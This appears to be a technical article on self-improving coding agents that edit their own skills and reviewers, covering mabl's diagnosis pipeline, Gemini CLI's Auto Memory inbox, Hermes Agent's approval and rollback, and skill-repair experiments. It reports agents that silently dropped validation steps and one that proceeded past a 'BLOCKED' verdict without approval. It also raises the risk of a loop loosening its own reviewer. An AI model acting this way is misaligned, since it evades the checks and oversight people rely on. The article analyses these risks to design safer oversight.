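Evaluation datasets and bot configurations raise a different problem, because edits to them can alter the checks that other changes must pass. For example, a test query that asks for a flowchart as an image file should not activate the skill that writes diagrams as text. If someone labels the query as one that should, an overly broad skill description will pass the first tier and a correct one will fail. Similarly, if someone changes the bot's settings to treat a missing scope section as trivial, the bot will stop flagging skills that lack one. Neither edit would look dangerous or affect a user directly, but harm could come later from the flawed changes they let through.

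How serious this is depends on details that Salesforce hasn't published. The exempt datasets may be unrelated to the loop's three tiers, and the exempt settings may cover only things like notification messages. But Salesforce also runs a second loop that edits the review bot, and in its first cycle that loop made four improvements to the bot's best-practice guidance and severity ratings. If those files count as bot configuration, the system could make its own reviewer less strict without a person's approval.

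Some other organisations are more cautious about files of this kind. Meta's system for merging low-risk code, RADAR, works partly from runbooks, which resemble skills in that they are stored prompts for particular kinds of code change. It excludes any runbook with "test" in its name, so that test infrastructure doesn't change without human oversight (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*). PyTorch (2026), the machine-learning project, will consider merging code that nobody has reviewed if a person has reviewed the program that verifies it. Salesforce may do nearly the reverse, requiring human review for the skills but not for some of what tests them. Customer.io's *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, however, also puts configuration files among the routine changes that need only basic evidence.

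Classifying a file by what it controls would be more sensible. A change to the colour of a bot's messages can merge automatically, but a change to which faults the bot reports deserves the same scrutiny as the skills the bot reviews. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a workable version of this approach for a web-hosting company. A person always reviews changes to certain protected paths. When an engineer disputes the classifier's risk rating, staff examine the case before they add it to the tests.

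### Losing the comments that drive the loop

The second difficulty is that the loop relies on comments from human reviewers, whose review Salesforce wants to make optional. If skills merged without human review, there would be few human comments, and the loop would still discard comments from bots. The next time a convention changed, people might not flag the outdated skills, and the lack of comments would again look like convergence.

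Reviewing a random sample would preserve some of this information, but the present thresholds would make it hard to use. At cycle 7's volume of 34 pull requests, people would have to review 44% of them to reach 15. If they reviewed one in ten, they would probably see none or one of the five that revealed the outdated fields. Salesforce would have to collect comments over several months or act on fewer comments, which would again risk following one reviewer's taste. It could also use evidence from later stages, such as users' corrections when an agent follows a skill badly.

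Salesforce says it will keep the human reviewer until the review bot has earned trust. For now, a person accepts some of the bot's comments, disputes others and catches what it missed. The second loop feeds these reactions back to the bot. The company expects false alarms to fall and coverage to grow until the bot crosses a confidence threshold and the human reviewer becomes optional.

This order is reasonable, and it addresses the worry that Salesforce might remove people too soon. But the company gives no figure for the threshold, and the reactions it relies on are ambiguous. An author may silently make a suggested change without agreeing with it, just to merge, and reviewers may say nothing about an important issue because they missed it. Since the bot also learns to stop flagging what people don't care about, careless reviewers could teach it to overlook the same faults they do. The bot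 and the reviewers would then agree more and more often, which would look like a reason to trust the bot.

The same ambiguity affects a test described by Stark of Ona, a company that offers automated code review. For two weeks Ona tracked pull requests that human reviewers approved without adding anything, and it used the pattern to decide which changes its agent could approve. The pattern shows where reviewers made no visible difference, but not whether they had looked closely.

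Meta's requirements are more concrete. Adams and colleagues report that before RADAR can merge a runbook's changes without a person, the runbook needs a 60-day record with no production incidents, few reverts, few human rejections and a minimum number of merged changes. Meta also limits how many changes a runbook can merge per day, and a runbook with a history of reverts loses its eligibility. Changes that RADAR reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused incidents a fiftieth as often. Much of that difference must be due to RADAR selecting safer changes to review.

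Salesforce could adopt a similar test for its bot, though a meaningful record is harder to establish for skills than for code. Broken code often fails visibly, and engineers revert it. A skill with a bad instruction may produce mediocre work for months before anyone traces the problem to the instruction, so 60 days without a reported problem would be much weaker evidence. A good record under one set of conventions also wouldn't show that the bot could recognise when the conventions had changed. In cycle 7, human reviewers had to point out such a change.

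## mabl: checking a proposed cause against the source code

mabl's pipeline proposes changes to the code of its test-writing agent, not to skill files. It is relevant here because mabl reports how often its automatic diagnoses are right, which Warp and Salesforce do not. The pipeline also starts from run records, which Salesforce's editing agent does not appear to open.

The test-writing agent clicks through a customer's web application in a browser, saves its actions as the steps of a test, and adds assertions, which check that the application behaves as it should.

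### One model reads the run, another reads the code

mabl's *A look inside our auto reliability agent pipeline* describes a review agent that reads the record of every test-writing session in mabl's cloud, including messages, tool calls, page snapshots and the agent's written reasoning. It reports the symptoms and suggests a cause. mabl deliberately gives it no access to the source code. A second agent, the investigator, runs on Claude and can read the code. It must confirm or refute the suspected cause before any agent writes a fix.

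An engineer used to do the investigator's job. Leidal writes in *Three years of building agents in production part 2* that the review agent flagged the sessions that deserved attention, and an engineer then read the logs and worked out the fix.

mabl withholds the code because it wants the review agent to describe a failure as a user would experience it, without getting drawn into details of the implementation. That is plausible, though mabl has not published a comparison with a review agent that can read the code. One risk is that the investigator starts with the review agent's guess in front of it and may be inclined to agree. mabl tries to prevent this by telling the investigator to verify or debunk the guess. It could also hide the guess in a sample of cases and see whether the investigator reaches a different conclusion.

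Once the investigator confirms a cause, another agent writes the fix and a regression test, which should fail if the same fault returns. Simulated reviewers criticise the change, and the pipeline runs the changed code in a local copy of the test-writing agent. It then opens a pull request for a person to merge or reject.

On its first real overnight run, the pipeline grouped 82 sessions into four clusters by symptom and produced eight pull requests. mabl doesn't explain why there were more pull requests than clusters. One symptom may have had several causes, or one fix may have needed changes in several repositories. mabl also doesn't report how many of the eight its engineers merged.

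### What the accuracy figures cover

mabl puts the review agent's accuracy at about 100% for symptoms and about 75 to 80% for causes. It gives another 100% for routing, which means pointing the investigator to the right tool and session even when the suspected cause is wrong. The company says it monitored thousands of sessions, but it gives no method for these figures. Readers can't tell how many diagnoses anyone checked, who judged them, or what counted as correct, whereas research methods for attributing failures can be scored against known answers. If mabl treated the investigator's verdict as the right answer, the figure for causes shows only how often two models agreed.

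It also matters whether mabl counted sessions or bugs. Suppose 80 of 100 failed sessions come from one bug that the review agent diagnoses correctly, and the other 20 come from ten bugs that it misdiagnoses. The agent would be correct for 80% of the sessions but for only one of the 11 bugs.

The figure for symptoms is easier to believe, because anyone with the run record can look up a quoted error. mabl explains the figure by saying that every error, failing tool and message number in the reports matches the record. But that does not show whether the review agent overlooked other failures.

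An agent can also accurately quote an error message that is itself false. One of mabl's engineers wrote a fix by hand that would have reported a step as skipped because it was disabled, even when the real reason was a workspace-wide feature setting. Two of the simulated reviewers caught the mistake. If they hadn't, the review agent could have quoted the message accurately and still misled the investigator.

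The run record can confirm a symptom, but confirming a suspected cause takes different evidence, because the record of one run rarely shows whether the failure would have happened without that cause.

This is why exact quotations are useful to the investigator. It can search the code for an error such as "mablFind is not defined", and a message number saves it from reading a 500-line transcript. A person reviewing a skill patch would benefit from the same details. In the invoice example, a reviewer can check in seconds whether extract.py returned "4 March 2026" in message 12, but might have to read the whole run to check a claim that the agent confused two date formats.

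mabl does not report the investigator's accuracy, which would be the most useful figure for someone deciding whether to merge a fix. If the review agent's error rate of 20 to 25% applied to the eight pull requests, about two would have been based on a wrong cause without further checking. The investigator should reduce that number, but mabl does not report how often the investigator rejects a suspected cause or how often the causes it confirms are wrong.

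### The deleted step that came back

In one session, the review agent reported that the test-writing agent kept trying to delete a step and that "the delete operation is failing on the backend server". The investigator compared the run record with the server code and found that the deletion had worked. The step was gone by message 463 but reappeared at message 467 because a process that replays steps to validate them had restored the recorder's state.

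A help note from mabl describes what is probably the same feature. The agent replays steps it has created to check that they still work. If one fails, the agent undoes that step and tries another approach.

The two agents' reports contain three claims that need separate checks:

| Claim | Type | Evidence that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent kept trying to delete the step | Symptom, correct | The run record |
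| The server failed to delete the step | Suspected cause, false | The step's absence by message 463, and the server code |
| The replay recreated the step | Confirmed cause | The step's return at message 467, and the replay code |

If the record showed the step missing at message 463, someone without access to the code could have rejected the server explanation. Finding the real cause required the code as well.

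mabl expects that a code-writing model given only the first diagnosis would have changed the limit on retries. An invented patch of that kind might look like this:

```
Diagnosis: the server fails to delete the step.

-MAX_DELETE_ATTEMPTS = 1
+MAX_DELETE_ATTEMPTS = 5
```

A reviewer who saw only the diagnosis and this patch would probably have approved it, because the symptom was real, the explanation sounded likely, and a few retries seemed harmless. A regression test based on the same diagnosis would also have passed, because it would have simulated a server that fails once and checked that the software retries. In production, the first deletion would succeed, so the retries would never run and the replay would still restore the step. Engineers might then take the next report less seriously because they thought they had fixed the problem.

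A proposer that can edit only a skill could make a similar mistake. It might tell the agent to check that a deleted step is gone and to delete it again if it isn't. An agent that checked at message 463 would find the step gone, but the step would return four messages later. If the agent checked after the replay, it could delete the step again, but another replay might restore it.

Each pull request would be more helpful if it showed the explanation the investigator rejected and the observation that ruled it out. mabl says its pull requests contain a complete chain of evidence, but it has not published an example, so it is unclear whether they include these details.

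### Tests and reviews after the diagnosis

The regression test checks for the fault that the investigator identified, and the local run shows that the changed code works. Neither necessarily shows that this fault caused the customer's failure. To show that, someone has to reproduce the failure with the old code and see it disappear with the new code. In the deleted-step case, the test would delete a step, trigger a replay and check whether the step had returned. The retry patch would fail this test, which checks for the symptom and so works even if the diagnosis is wrong.

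Agents may also skip the slower tests. mabl's *How we built a system for AI agents to ship real code* reports that when the company's coding agents have trouble launching the application, they often drop large parts of their validation plans without saying so. In mabl's *notes from the floor*, an engineer describes a trial in which a separate agent, unable to edit code, demanded evidence that each change worked. This agent correctly identified fixes that needed a live test, but the agent coordinating the work found ways to avoid the test. Once, an agent reasoned that it could proceed despite a verdict of "BLOCKED" and did so without asking anyone for approval.

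Those accounts concern mabl's other coding work, but the pipeline would have the same weakness if an agent could decide to proceed without the investigator's verdict. A safer design would have ordinary software block the fix until the investigator records a verdict.

For high-stakes changes, six simulated reviewers examine the patch for problems such as errors, security flaws and unnecessary code. Machine review can also help with a growing volume of proposals, but at mabl it once went through nine rounds on a single pull request. mabl says each criticism was technically valid, but by the ninth round the reviewer was trying to change how a basic data-reading function behaved to cover a very unlikely case.

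mabl therefore introduced a stopping rule. The system now gets three rounds on any one theme. It then has to set the engineering risk against the realistic threats, record what it is leaving unfixed, and stop. This seems sensible for a patch meant to fix one diagnosed cause, since later rounds can add changes that have little to do with the diagnosis and that a person still has to read. Much depends on how the system decides that two criticisms share a theme. The person merging the patch should also see the list of unfixed problems, because they may disagree about which ones matter.

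More rounds of review wouldn't necessarily expose a false diagnosis. mabl's *Six AI reviewers improved a PR that shouldn't have existed* describes a panel that reviewed about 550 lines of new code whose only effect on the product was one line in a debugging log. The reviewers made the code safer and better named, but none of their findings addressed whether mabl needed it. They had to attach every finding to a particular line, so they couldn't object to the whole change. Each reviewer must now recommend shipping, splitting or cutting a change before anyone improves it. Without that step, a panel might have suggested a better name for the retry limit without addressing whether the limit was needed.

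mabl's rules require one human approval for every merge. An AI reviewer can block a pull request but cannot approve one. People also start each batch in the pipeline and settle occasional questions about architecture.

### A serious defect with a score of 95

The review agent gives each session a quality score, but mabl found the score a misleading guide to what needed fixing. The company's most expensive defect scored 95 out of 100 because the test-writing agent handled the failure so well. A high score may mean only that the agent found a workaround, left a clear note about unfinished work, or asked for help. mabl now judges severity by the number of sessions in a cluster and the effort wasted.

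An agent can hide a fault in a skill in the same way. If someone moves extract.py without updating the invoice skill, the agent might search for the script on every run, find it and still enter each invoice correctly. A test gate that compared only the entries would miss the problem, but one that also compared time and token use could catch it.

Overall results can also make an improved agent look worse. After mabl rebuilt its test-writing agent, customers saved a smaller share of the tests it wrote, even though the review agent found far fewer problems. mabl's *Rebuilding an AI agent the right way* attributes the fall to users who left before the agent had written any assertions, and says these were not agent failures. But some of those users may have left because the agent was doing badly.

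### Whether the failure recurs

mabl has not yet shown that failures become less common after its fixes. It names this as the next thing to measure, and says it would separate shipping a number of pull requests from eliminating that number of bug types.

Whether a failure recurs after a fix is a good test of the diagnosis because competing explanations imply different results. If the replay was restoring deleted steps, fixing it should nearly eliminate that failure, while shipping the retry patch instead would have left the failure rate about the same.

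The failure rate has to be calculated over the sessions in which the failure could occur. Suppose 300 sessions in one week involve a deletion followed by a replay, and the deleted step returns in 30 of them. A month later, there are only 100 such sessions in a week, and the step returns in ten. The number of failures has fallen by two thirds, but the rate is still 10%, so the fix has had no effect. Such a drop could easily happen at mabl, whose rebuilt agent deleted steps far less often than the old one.

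A rate can also rise for a good reason. Leidal reports that when mabl switched the agent to Google's Gemini 3, the review agent found more hardcoded values in the tests. The new model was finishing tests that the previous one had never completed, which gave it more opportunities to hardcode values.

Rare failures take longer to assess. If a failure used to affect one in ten relevant sessions, the chance of seeing none in the next 30 by luck is 0.9^30, or about 4%. If it affected one in 100, it would take about 300 sessions without a failure to reach similar confidence. Both calculations assume that the sessions are independent. A team that uses a skill twice a week might not have enough evidence for years.

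How mabl recognises a failure also matters. If it counts a particular error message, a patch that rewords the message will reduce the count to zero without fixing anything. Checking whether deleted steps return would avoid this problem, but a workaround could still lower the failure rate without removing the cause.

mabl is well placed to make these measurements because its review agent already reads every cloud session. If the company recorded which symptoms disappeared after each fix, it could also estimate how often the investigator had confirmed the right cause.

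## Gemini CLI and Hermes Agent: approval by the individual user

Warp, Salesforce and mabl send changes through a shared repository, where a colleague can review them. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, and Hermes Agent, Nous Research's open-source agent, leave the review to the person using the agent. That person may have nobody to give a second opinion, but they usually saw the task go wrong. In Warp's demo, Ben would have been better placed than Lloyd to notice that the patch had changed his reason.

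The two agents differ mainly in when the user decides on a change. Gemini CLI's Auto Memory feature puts each proposed skill change in an inbox, where it has no effect until the user accepts it. By default, Hermes changes its skills immediately and keeps a record that lets the user undo a change later.

### How Auto Memory drafts a change

Auto Memory is experimental, and users have to turn it on in a settings file. According to Google's *Auto Memory*, the feature runs in the background when a session starts and looks through the transcripts of earlier sessions. A session is eligible if it has been idle for at least three hours and contains at least ten messages from the user. Auto Memory skips sessions run by sub-agents, which are helpers the main agent starts for part of a task.

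These rules keep out unfinished work and trivial exchanges, but they also exclude some useful corrections. If a clerk asks the agent to enter one invoice, points out a swapped date and leaves after four messages, Auto Memory will never read the exchange.

An extraction agent goes through an index of the eligible sessions, reads those that seem to contain lasting facts or repeated procedures, and drafts candidates. A candidate can be a new skill, a patch to an existing skill, or an update to the agent's memory (the files of facts and preferences that it reads in later sessions). The extraction agent drafts candidates only when the evidence is strong, so many runs add nothing to the inbox.

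Google describes a search for patterns but no separate step for establishing causes. Yet one intended use is to record hard-won fixes for project-specific problems, and recording a fix implies a claim about what caused the problem. Suppose a build fails, then works again after the user clears a cache and restarts a server. The transcript shows that both steps came before the success, but not that both were necessary. A skill drafted from it might tell the agent to restart the server every time. The extraction agent runs on a preview version of Google's Gemini Flash model, and Google warns that the results depend on how well the model can distinguish lasting patterns from one-off incidents.

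### What the trial application shows

Before a skill patch reaches the inbox, Auto Memory tries applying it without changing the real file. A patch contains the wording it replaces, usually with some unchanged lines around it, so the software can check whether those lines still match the current text. If the user has reworded step 2 of the invoice skill since the extraction agent read it, a patch that replaces the old wording will fail.

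A successful trial shows only that the patch can be applied to the file. A patch with an instruction to read every supplier's dates as month first would pass, as long as the line it replaces is still there. No agent carries out a task with the new text, so the user doesn't learn whether the patch fixes the original problem or causes a regression.

### Deciding in the inbox

When a run produces candidates, Gemini CLI tells the user how many items are waiting. The user opens the inbox with a command, reads the full text of a proposed skill, and either discards it or saves it for one project or all their projects. They can also apply or reject each patch to an existing skill. A newly accepted skill becomes available in the next session. The extraction agent cannot edit the active memory files, settings or credentials itself.

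Google's list of what the user can do in the inbox doesn't include opening the session that a candidate came from. This matters little if the user reads the patch the same afternoon and remembers what happened, but items can wait in the inbox indefinitely. Gemini CLI began deleting chat history after 30 days by default in March 2026, according to Google's *Gemini CLI release notes*, so a user who opens the inbox after six weeks may find a patch whose evidence no longer exists. Quoting the relevant message or error in each candidate would solve this. Google tells the extraction agent to remove secrets and not to copy large tool outputs, but a short quotation would follow both instructions.

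### Who can still use Auto Memory

Google released the inbox command on 23 April 2026 and a new version of the inbox on 12 May. A week later, Lyalin and Mullen (2026) announced in *An important update* that Gemini CLI would stop serving free users and subscribers to Google's AI Pro and Ultra plans on 18 June. Most individuals therefore had the inbox for only eight weeks. Google wanted them to move to a new product, Antigravity CLI.

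Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts* confirms that organisations with a Standard or Enterprise licence keep their access. People who use a paid API key also keep theirs. Gemini CLI is still under development, and Releasebot's *Gemini CLI Updates & Release Notes* lists a new version on 14 October 2026. Lyalin and Mullen wrote that Antigravity CLI would support skills but would lack some Gemini CLI features at first. They did not mention Auto Memory.

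### How Hermes changes its skills

Hermes edits skills with a tool called skill_manage. It may do this during a conversation, for instance after the user corrects it or it finds a way past repeated errors. It also runs a background review about every ten agent turns, according to Nous Research's *Curator*. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026), a study of how self-improving agents' skills can go wrong, ran this review and describes it as a full second agent turn of up to 16 steps. In the version studied, the reviewing agent had to open a skill before patching it.

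The review draws on the accumulated record of the agent's work, so it has better evidence of what happened than Warp's improver had in the demo. However, little of that evidence ends up in the skill. Nous Research wants skills to contain "lessons, not logs". Each warning should be a general rule with one clause explaining the mechanism, and should leave out dates, issue numbers and the story of the incident. An invented example:

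```
Read numeric dates as day first, because suppliers use
the European format.
```

The clause after the comma is a diagnosis, and a clerk who deals with American suppliers can immediately see that it is wrong. The rule would be harder to question without that clause. But six months later, the clerk won't be able to tell from the line which invoice prompted it.

Hermes also checks the form of the skills the agent writes. It warns the agent if a skill file exceeds about 24,000 characters, has more than 60 reference files, or reads like a list of incidents, but the warnings never block a change. A separate optional scanner looks for dangerous patterns. Neither check tests whether the agent does better work with the edited skill.

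### The approval setting

Users can approve changes in advance by turning on the write_approval setting. Hermes then holds every write made through skill_manage, whether it comes from a conversation or from the background review. This includes new skills, patches, deletions and changes to supporting files. The held changes survive a restart. The user can list them with one-line summaries, see the lines added and removed, and approve or reject them one at a time or all at once. Nous Research suggests the setting for small models that misjudge what they have learned, for secure environments, and for anyone who wants to watch the process.

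The option to approve everything at once is convenient, but it lets users easily accept a batch after reading only the summaries. A summary such as "clarify date handling" could describe either a good patch or a bad one.

Reviewing on a phone is riskier still, because the messaging apps that Hermes works through show only part of a long patch, and a user could approve lines they never saw. The full text is available at the command line and in the file where Hermes stores the pending change. Hermes could prevent this by disabling approval in a chat app whenever the patch is cut short.

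### Edits to hand-written and pinned skills

The background review can patch any skill it learns from, including hand-written skills, skills installed from elsewhere, and those supplied with Hermes, as well as the agent's own, because a lesson should go into whichever skill governs the task. This avoids the difficulty at Warp, where the improver can only work around a fault in the shared skill. However, the agent can also rewrite instructions that a person worded carefully for a reason the agent doesn't know.

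When an installed skill is edited, Hermes treats it as locally modified, so updates no longer overwrite it. This protects the user's own changes, but if the background review made the edit, the user might miss the publisher's later corrections without knowing that the skill had changed.

Shared folders carry a similar risk. If several people's agents read skills from one folder that Hermes can write to, one person's agent can change everyone's instructions. Nous Research says that pointing Hermes at an external folder does not protect the folder from changes, and recommends restricting file permissions where shared skills must stay unchanged.

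Pinning a skill doesn't reliably prevent edits either. Nous Research writes in one passage that pinned skills are off-limits to skill_manage, but in another that a pin only prevents deletion and patches still go through. The passage allowing patches is more detailed and agrees with the description of the background review, so it is probably current. *Practice Makes Unsafe*, published in August 2026, describes a version that stopped the review from modifying pinned and supplied skills, so Nous Research may have removed this protection since. Someone who pinned a skill to preserve its wording should check whether the pin still does that, or turn on write approval.

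### Archiving and merging

A separate process, the curator, keeps skills from piling up. It runs at most once a week, when the agent has been idle for at least two hours, and by default it manages only skills that the background review created. Without using a model, it marks unused skills as stale and later archives them. The user can restore archived skills.

Nous Research gives the waiting periods as 14 and 30 days in one place and as 30 and 90 days in another. The installation tested in CodeCut's *Hermes Agent Can Write Its Own Skills* used 30 and 90. The difference would matter to a firm that files a tax return every quarter. With a 30-day limit, Hermes would archive the relevant skill between filings unless the user had pinned it or a scheduled job referred to it. The agent would then have to work without the skill or write a new one, even though the old one was intact.

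The curator can also use a model to merge overlapping skills, but only if the user turns this on. Merging changes the content of skills, so Hermes first takes a snapshot of the whole library. It keeps only two snapshots by default, so if merges run weekly, a user who notices a bad one after a month will probably need the record of individual changes. A preview option shows the proposed merges without carrying them out. In CodeCut's test, the preview correctly proposed merging three skills into one Hermes had written, but this was easy because CodeCut had created the three to overlap with it.

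### The record of changes and what rollback restores

Hermes keeps a ledger with an entry for each change made through skill_manage, by the curator, or by the user's own archive commands. Each entry identifies who made the change, what kind of change it was and which files it affected, and refers to stored copies of those files from before and after. Where possible, it also identifies the session that triggered the change. This is a simplified, invented entry:

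```
Entry 41    Actor: curator    Action: patch
Skill:      supplier-invoices
Before:     SKILL.md without a rule on date order
After:      SKILL.md with "Read numeric dates as day first"
Session:    the conversation in which the clerk corrected the date
```

The "curator" label covers both the background review and automatic archiving. "Agent" means the agent made the change during a conversation, and "user" means a person ran a command. With these labels, a user can separate edits they may have asked for from those made in the background.

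The session reference helps with root-cause analysis because the user can compare the new rule with what happened in the session. But unlike Tan and colleagues' system, the ledger has no field for the reason behind a patch, so the user has to infer it from the session and the wording of the patch.

One command reverses a single entry by restoring the affected files to their earlier state. Other skills don't change, but later edits to the same file seem likely to disappear. Suppose Hermes adds the date rule to SKILL.md on Monday and a correct rule about currencies to the same file on Tuesday. If the user rolls back Monday's entry, Hermes restores the file to its state before Monday's edit, with neither rule. Hermes saves the current state before every rollback, so the user could recover the currency rule, but only if they noticed it was missing.

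If Hermes cannot save the current state before a rollback, it leaves everything unchanged, but it lets an ordinary edit go ahead even when it cannot write the ledger entry. Nous Research describes the ledger as "telemetry, never a gate". Letting the edit proceed keeps a full disk or a damaged log from interrupting the agent's work, and would be reasonable if a person had approved the edit. By default nobody has, so the ledger may be the user's only way to find out about the edit and reverse it. It would be safer for Hermes to postpone background edits until it can record them.

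The user can also turn off the ledger, and Hermes may delete its oldest entries once it exceeds 5 MB. A person who edits SKILL.md in a text editor leaves no entry. An agent that changes the file with an ordinary shell command might not leave one either, and would probably bypass the approval setting too.

### How often Hermes rewrites a skill

Neither Google nor Nous Research appears to have published figures on how many proposed changes users accept, reject or later undo. However, *MerchantBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents run an online shop over a long period, provides independent data on how often different models write and patch skills in Hermes. Hermes created a skill for the shop in 17 of 24 runs. Of the eight models tested, only Claude Opus 4.8 never created one. The agents used 17 of the 18 resulting skills at least once.

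GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a skill in each of its three runs:

| Run | Patches to the skill | Recorded uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 17 |
| 2 | 15 | 10 |
| 3 | 7 | 13 |

Across the three runs, it made about three patches for every four uses. With write approval on, the user would have had to decide on a patch almost as often as the agent used the skill. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each reached 20 patches in a single run.

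In GPT-5.6 Sol's second run, the agent must have made at least four patches with no recorded use since the previous patch. Hermes counts a use only when it loads the skill into a conversation, so the agent may have kept following a skill it had already loaded. Otherwise, it was revising instructions it had not yet tried.

*MerchantBench* found that the skills varied in quality. In some, the agent had revised rules and cited evidence for the changes, while others were unstructured accumulations or duplicates. The patch counts don't show which edits helped, so they can't show how much a careful user would have gained by reviewing the edits.

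In CodeCut's much smaller test, the tester asked Hermes, running a 30-billion-parameter model on a local machine, to repair a broken script that trains a statistical model. Hermes fixed it in 14 tool calls and reported an accuracy of 1.0. It also said it had saved a skill on preparing data, although the prompt had not mentioned skills.

CodeCut calls the skill useful, but the perfect score is poor evidence of that. The original script measured the model's accuracy on the data used to train it. If Hermes kept that line of code, the score doesn't show that the model works on new data. A user who approved the skill because of the score could be approving a method nobody had properly tested. CodeCut concludes that Hermes reduces the work of writing and maintaining skills but does not remove the need for human review.

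### The case for correcting changes afterwards

When changes are this frequent, it makes sense to let the agent apply them and rely on the user to reverse the bad ones. A useful lesson then takes effect on the next task. If the change had to wait for approval, the agent would repeat the mistake until the user reviewed it. Many skills also concern things like report layout, where a bad edit wastes a few minutes and the user sees the result immediately.

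Users can also get better evidence by reviewing a patch after the agent has used it on several tasks, when they can see how the agent behaved with it. Neither Gemini CLI nor Hermes runs the agent with and without a patch before asking for approval, so a user who decides in advance can judge only the text.

All of this depends on the user noticing a problem and connecting it to the skill. Hermes records when it last patched each skill, which gives the user a place to start. But a user who would spot a bad report layout right away could miss a plausible but wrong date on an invoice. If they find the error three months later, they may have dozens of ledger entries to check.

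### The case for approval beforehand

Rolling back a skill cannot reverse a payment, recall an email or take back private information that the agent has sent to someone. It also doesn't correct memory entries or other skills that the agent wrote based on the faulty instruction. The user would have to find those separately.

Approval beforehand can prevent this kind of harm, but only if the user catches the fault. Someone who approves many harmless patches may stop reading them closely, and even a careful reader can miss a plausible error.

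Whether reviewing every patch is worthwhile depends mostly on what the skill allows the agent to do, and much less on how many patches there are. As an invented example, suppose Hermes writes 20 patches, one of them harmful, and the user needs two minutes to read each and has a 50% chance of spotting the harmful one. Reading them all takes 40 minutes. If repairing the damage later would take an hour, review saves 30 minutes on average, which is less than the time spent reading. If the harmful patch would instead send €5,000 to the wrong account with no prospect of recovery, the same 40 minutes of reading saves €2,500 on average.

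Users should therefore approve changes in advance when a skill involves payments, messages to other people or deleting data. They can reasonably correct changes to other skills afterwards. Hermes's approval setting doesn't make this distinction, because it holds either every skill write for approval or none. A user could partly make up for this by keeping the sensitive skills in a folder that Hermes cannot write to.

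Anthropic offers both manual review and automatic updates for dreaming, a related feature that reorganises an agent's memory rather than its skills. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes how the feature reads a memory store and up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store and leaves the original untouched. A developer can review the new store before attaching it to future sessions or discarding it, so, as in Gemini CLI's inbox, a reviewed change has no effect until someone accepts it. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) adds that developers can also choose to have memory updated automatically. Reviewing an entire rewritten store, in which entries may have been merged and replaced throughout, is much harder than checking a three-line patch. However, the developer can run the same tasks with both versions before choosing one, and can return to the old store if needed. The feature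 is still a research preview.

### What happens when the user does nothing

Many people never change a default setting, so the defaults probably determine how much review most skill changes get.

| Setting | If the user does nothing |
|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, as installed | Auto Memory proposes no changes |
| Gemini CLI with Auto Memory on | Proposed changes wait in the inbox |
| Hermes, as installed | Skill changes take effect and stay |
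| Hermes with write approval on | Skill changes wait for a decision |

A Gemini CLI user who ignores the proposals misses some improvements, while a Hermes user who pays no attention keeps whatever the agent wrote, good or bad. Google's default is safer for any single change, but few people may benefit from the feature because users have to turn it on, and those who do have already decided that they want to review proposals. Hermes's default applies to everyone who installs the agent, including people who don't know that it rewrites its own instructions.

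Nous Research has a good reason not to require approval for every change, since most users would soon tire of approving patches if an agent made 15 to a skill in one run. But Hermes already stores which skills the user has pinned, so by default it could hold patches to those skills for approval and apply the rest immediately.

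## Experiments on finding the cause of a skill failure

Reviewers need to know if the explanation for a skill change is right, whether they approve the change before or after it is made. mabl says its review agent identifies the correct cause about 75 to 80% of the time, but doesn't explain how it measured this. Research experiments offer stronger evidence because their tasks have known answers and researchers can rerun the agent after changing the skill.

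The main difficulty is that different faults can produce the same failed run. A wrong date in the ledger, for example, could have any of these causes:

| Fault | In the invoice skill | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong instruction | The skill says to read every date as month first | Correct the instruction |
| Ignored instruction | The skill says to read French dates as day first, but the agent doesn't do it | Keep the instruction and make it easier to follow |
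| Missing instruction | The skill doesn't mention date order | Add an instruction |
| Tool or task | extract.py swaps the day and month, or the invoice is illegible | Repair the script or the input, and leave the skill alone |

A proposer that mistakes an ignored instruction for a wrong one will rewrite good guidance. If it mistakes a wrong instruction for an ignored one, it will emphasise a bad instruction, which the agent will then follow more often. If it takes an ignored instruction for a missing one, it will add a second copy that the agent may also ignore.

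Faults outside the agent are common enough to matter. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) collected 100 failed runs from a tool-use benchmark and excluded 12 because the agent's behaviour hadn't caused the failure. A proposer that could edit only skills might still have written a patch for each of those 12 runs.

### Checking each instruction against the run

SkillPlumber, the system built by Tan and colleagues, first splits a skill into separate instructions, each with a condition and a behaviour that it requires or forbids. The judge model checks the run record for each condition before it labels the instruction.

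Their illustration is a skill for adding up orders. The run failed, and near the end the agent hit an error message, traced it to a stray space in a currency code, and fixed it. Someone skimming the record would probably suspect that error first, but the labels point to something else:

| Instruction | What happened | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Read each order's currency | The agent read it | Followed |
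| Settle the total in US dollars | All the orders were in euros, so the agent decided not to convert | Not followed |
| Round the total to cents | The agent rounded it | Followed |
| Subtract any refunds | There were no refunds | Not covered |

The skill was right about dollars. The revision keeps the instruction and adds that it applies even when all the orders share one currency.

Hiding the outcome from the judge helps with the hindsight problem that Cook described, since the judge can't work backwards from a known failure. A separate root-cause agent sees the outcome and examines each instruction. If an instruction was skipped, it considers why, and whether following it would have helped. If an instruction was followed, it considers whether the instruction is wrong or incomplete. It can also overrule a label when the run record supports a different reading. Missing instructions have no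 label, so the root-cause agent has to find them by reading the record, as other methods do.

The root-cause agent then revises the skill, and a fresh agent tries the task again with only the revised skill and the task description. This repeats for up to five revisions, stopping early if the task passes or the root-cause agent finds no edit worth making. With GPT-5.5, the root-cause agent gave up on 17 of 117 failed tasks. Letting the agent give up is useful because a proposer that must always produce a patch will produce one even when the tool is at fault.

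### How much the revisions helped

Tan and colleagues tested three models on 207 tasks from three benchmarks of professional and software-engineering work. An ordinary program checked whether each task passed. Each model wrote its own initial skill before attempting the task and later did its own judging and diagnosis.

Two earlier methods started from the same initial skills. SkillRevise diagnoses failures using stored repair principles. CoEvoSkills develops a skill against its own substitute test, then submits the passing versions to the real test. Tan and colleagues ran CoEvoSkills only with GPT-5.5 because of its cost.

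| Tasks solved, out of 207 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 88 | 85 | 73 |
| Initial skill | 90 | 90 | 71 |
| SkillRevise | 124 | 128 | 105 |
| CoEvoSkills | 123 | Not run | Not run |
| SkillPlumber | 143 | 146 | 134 |

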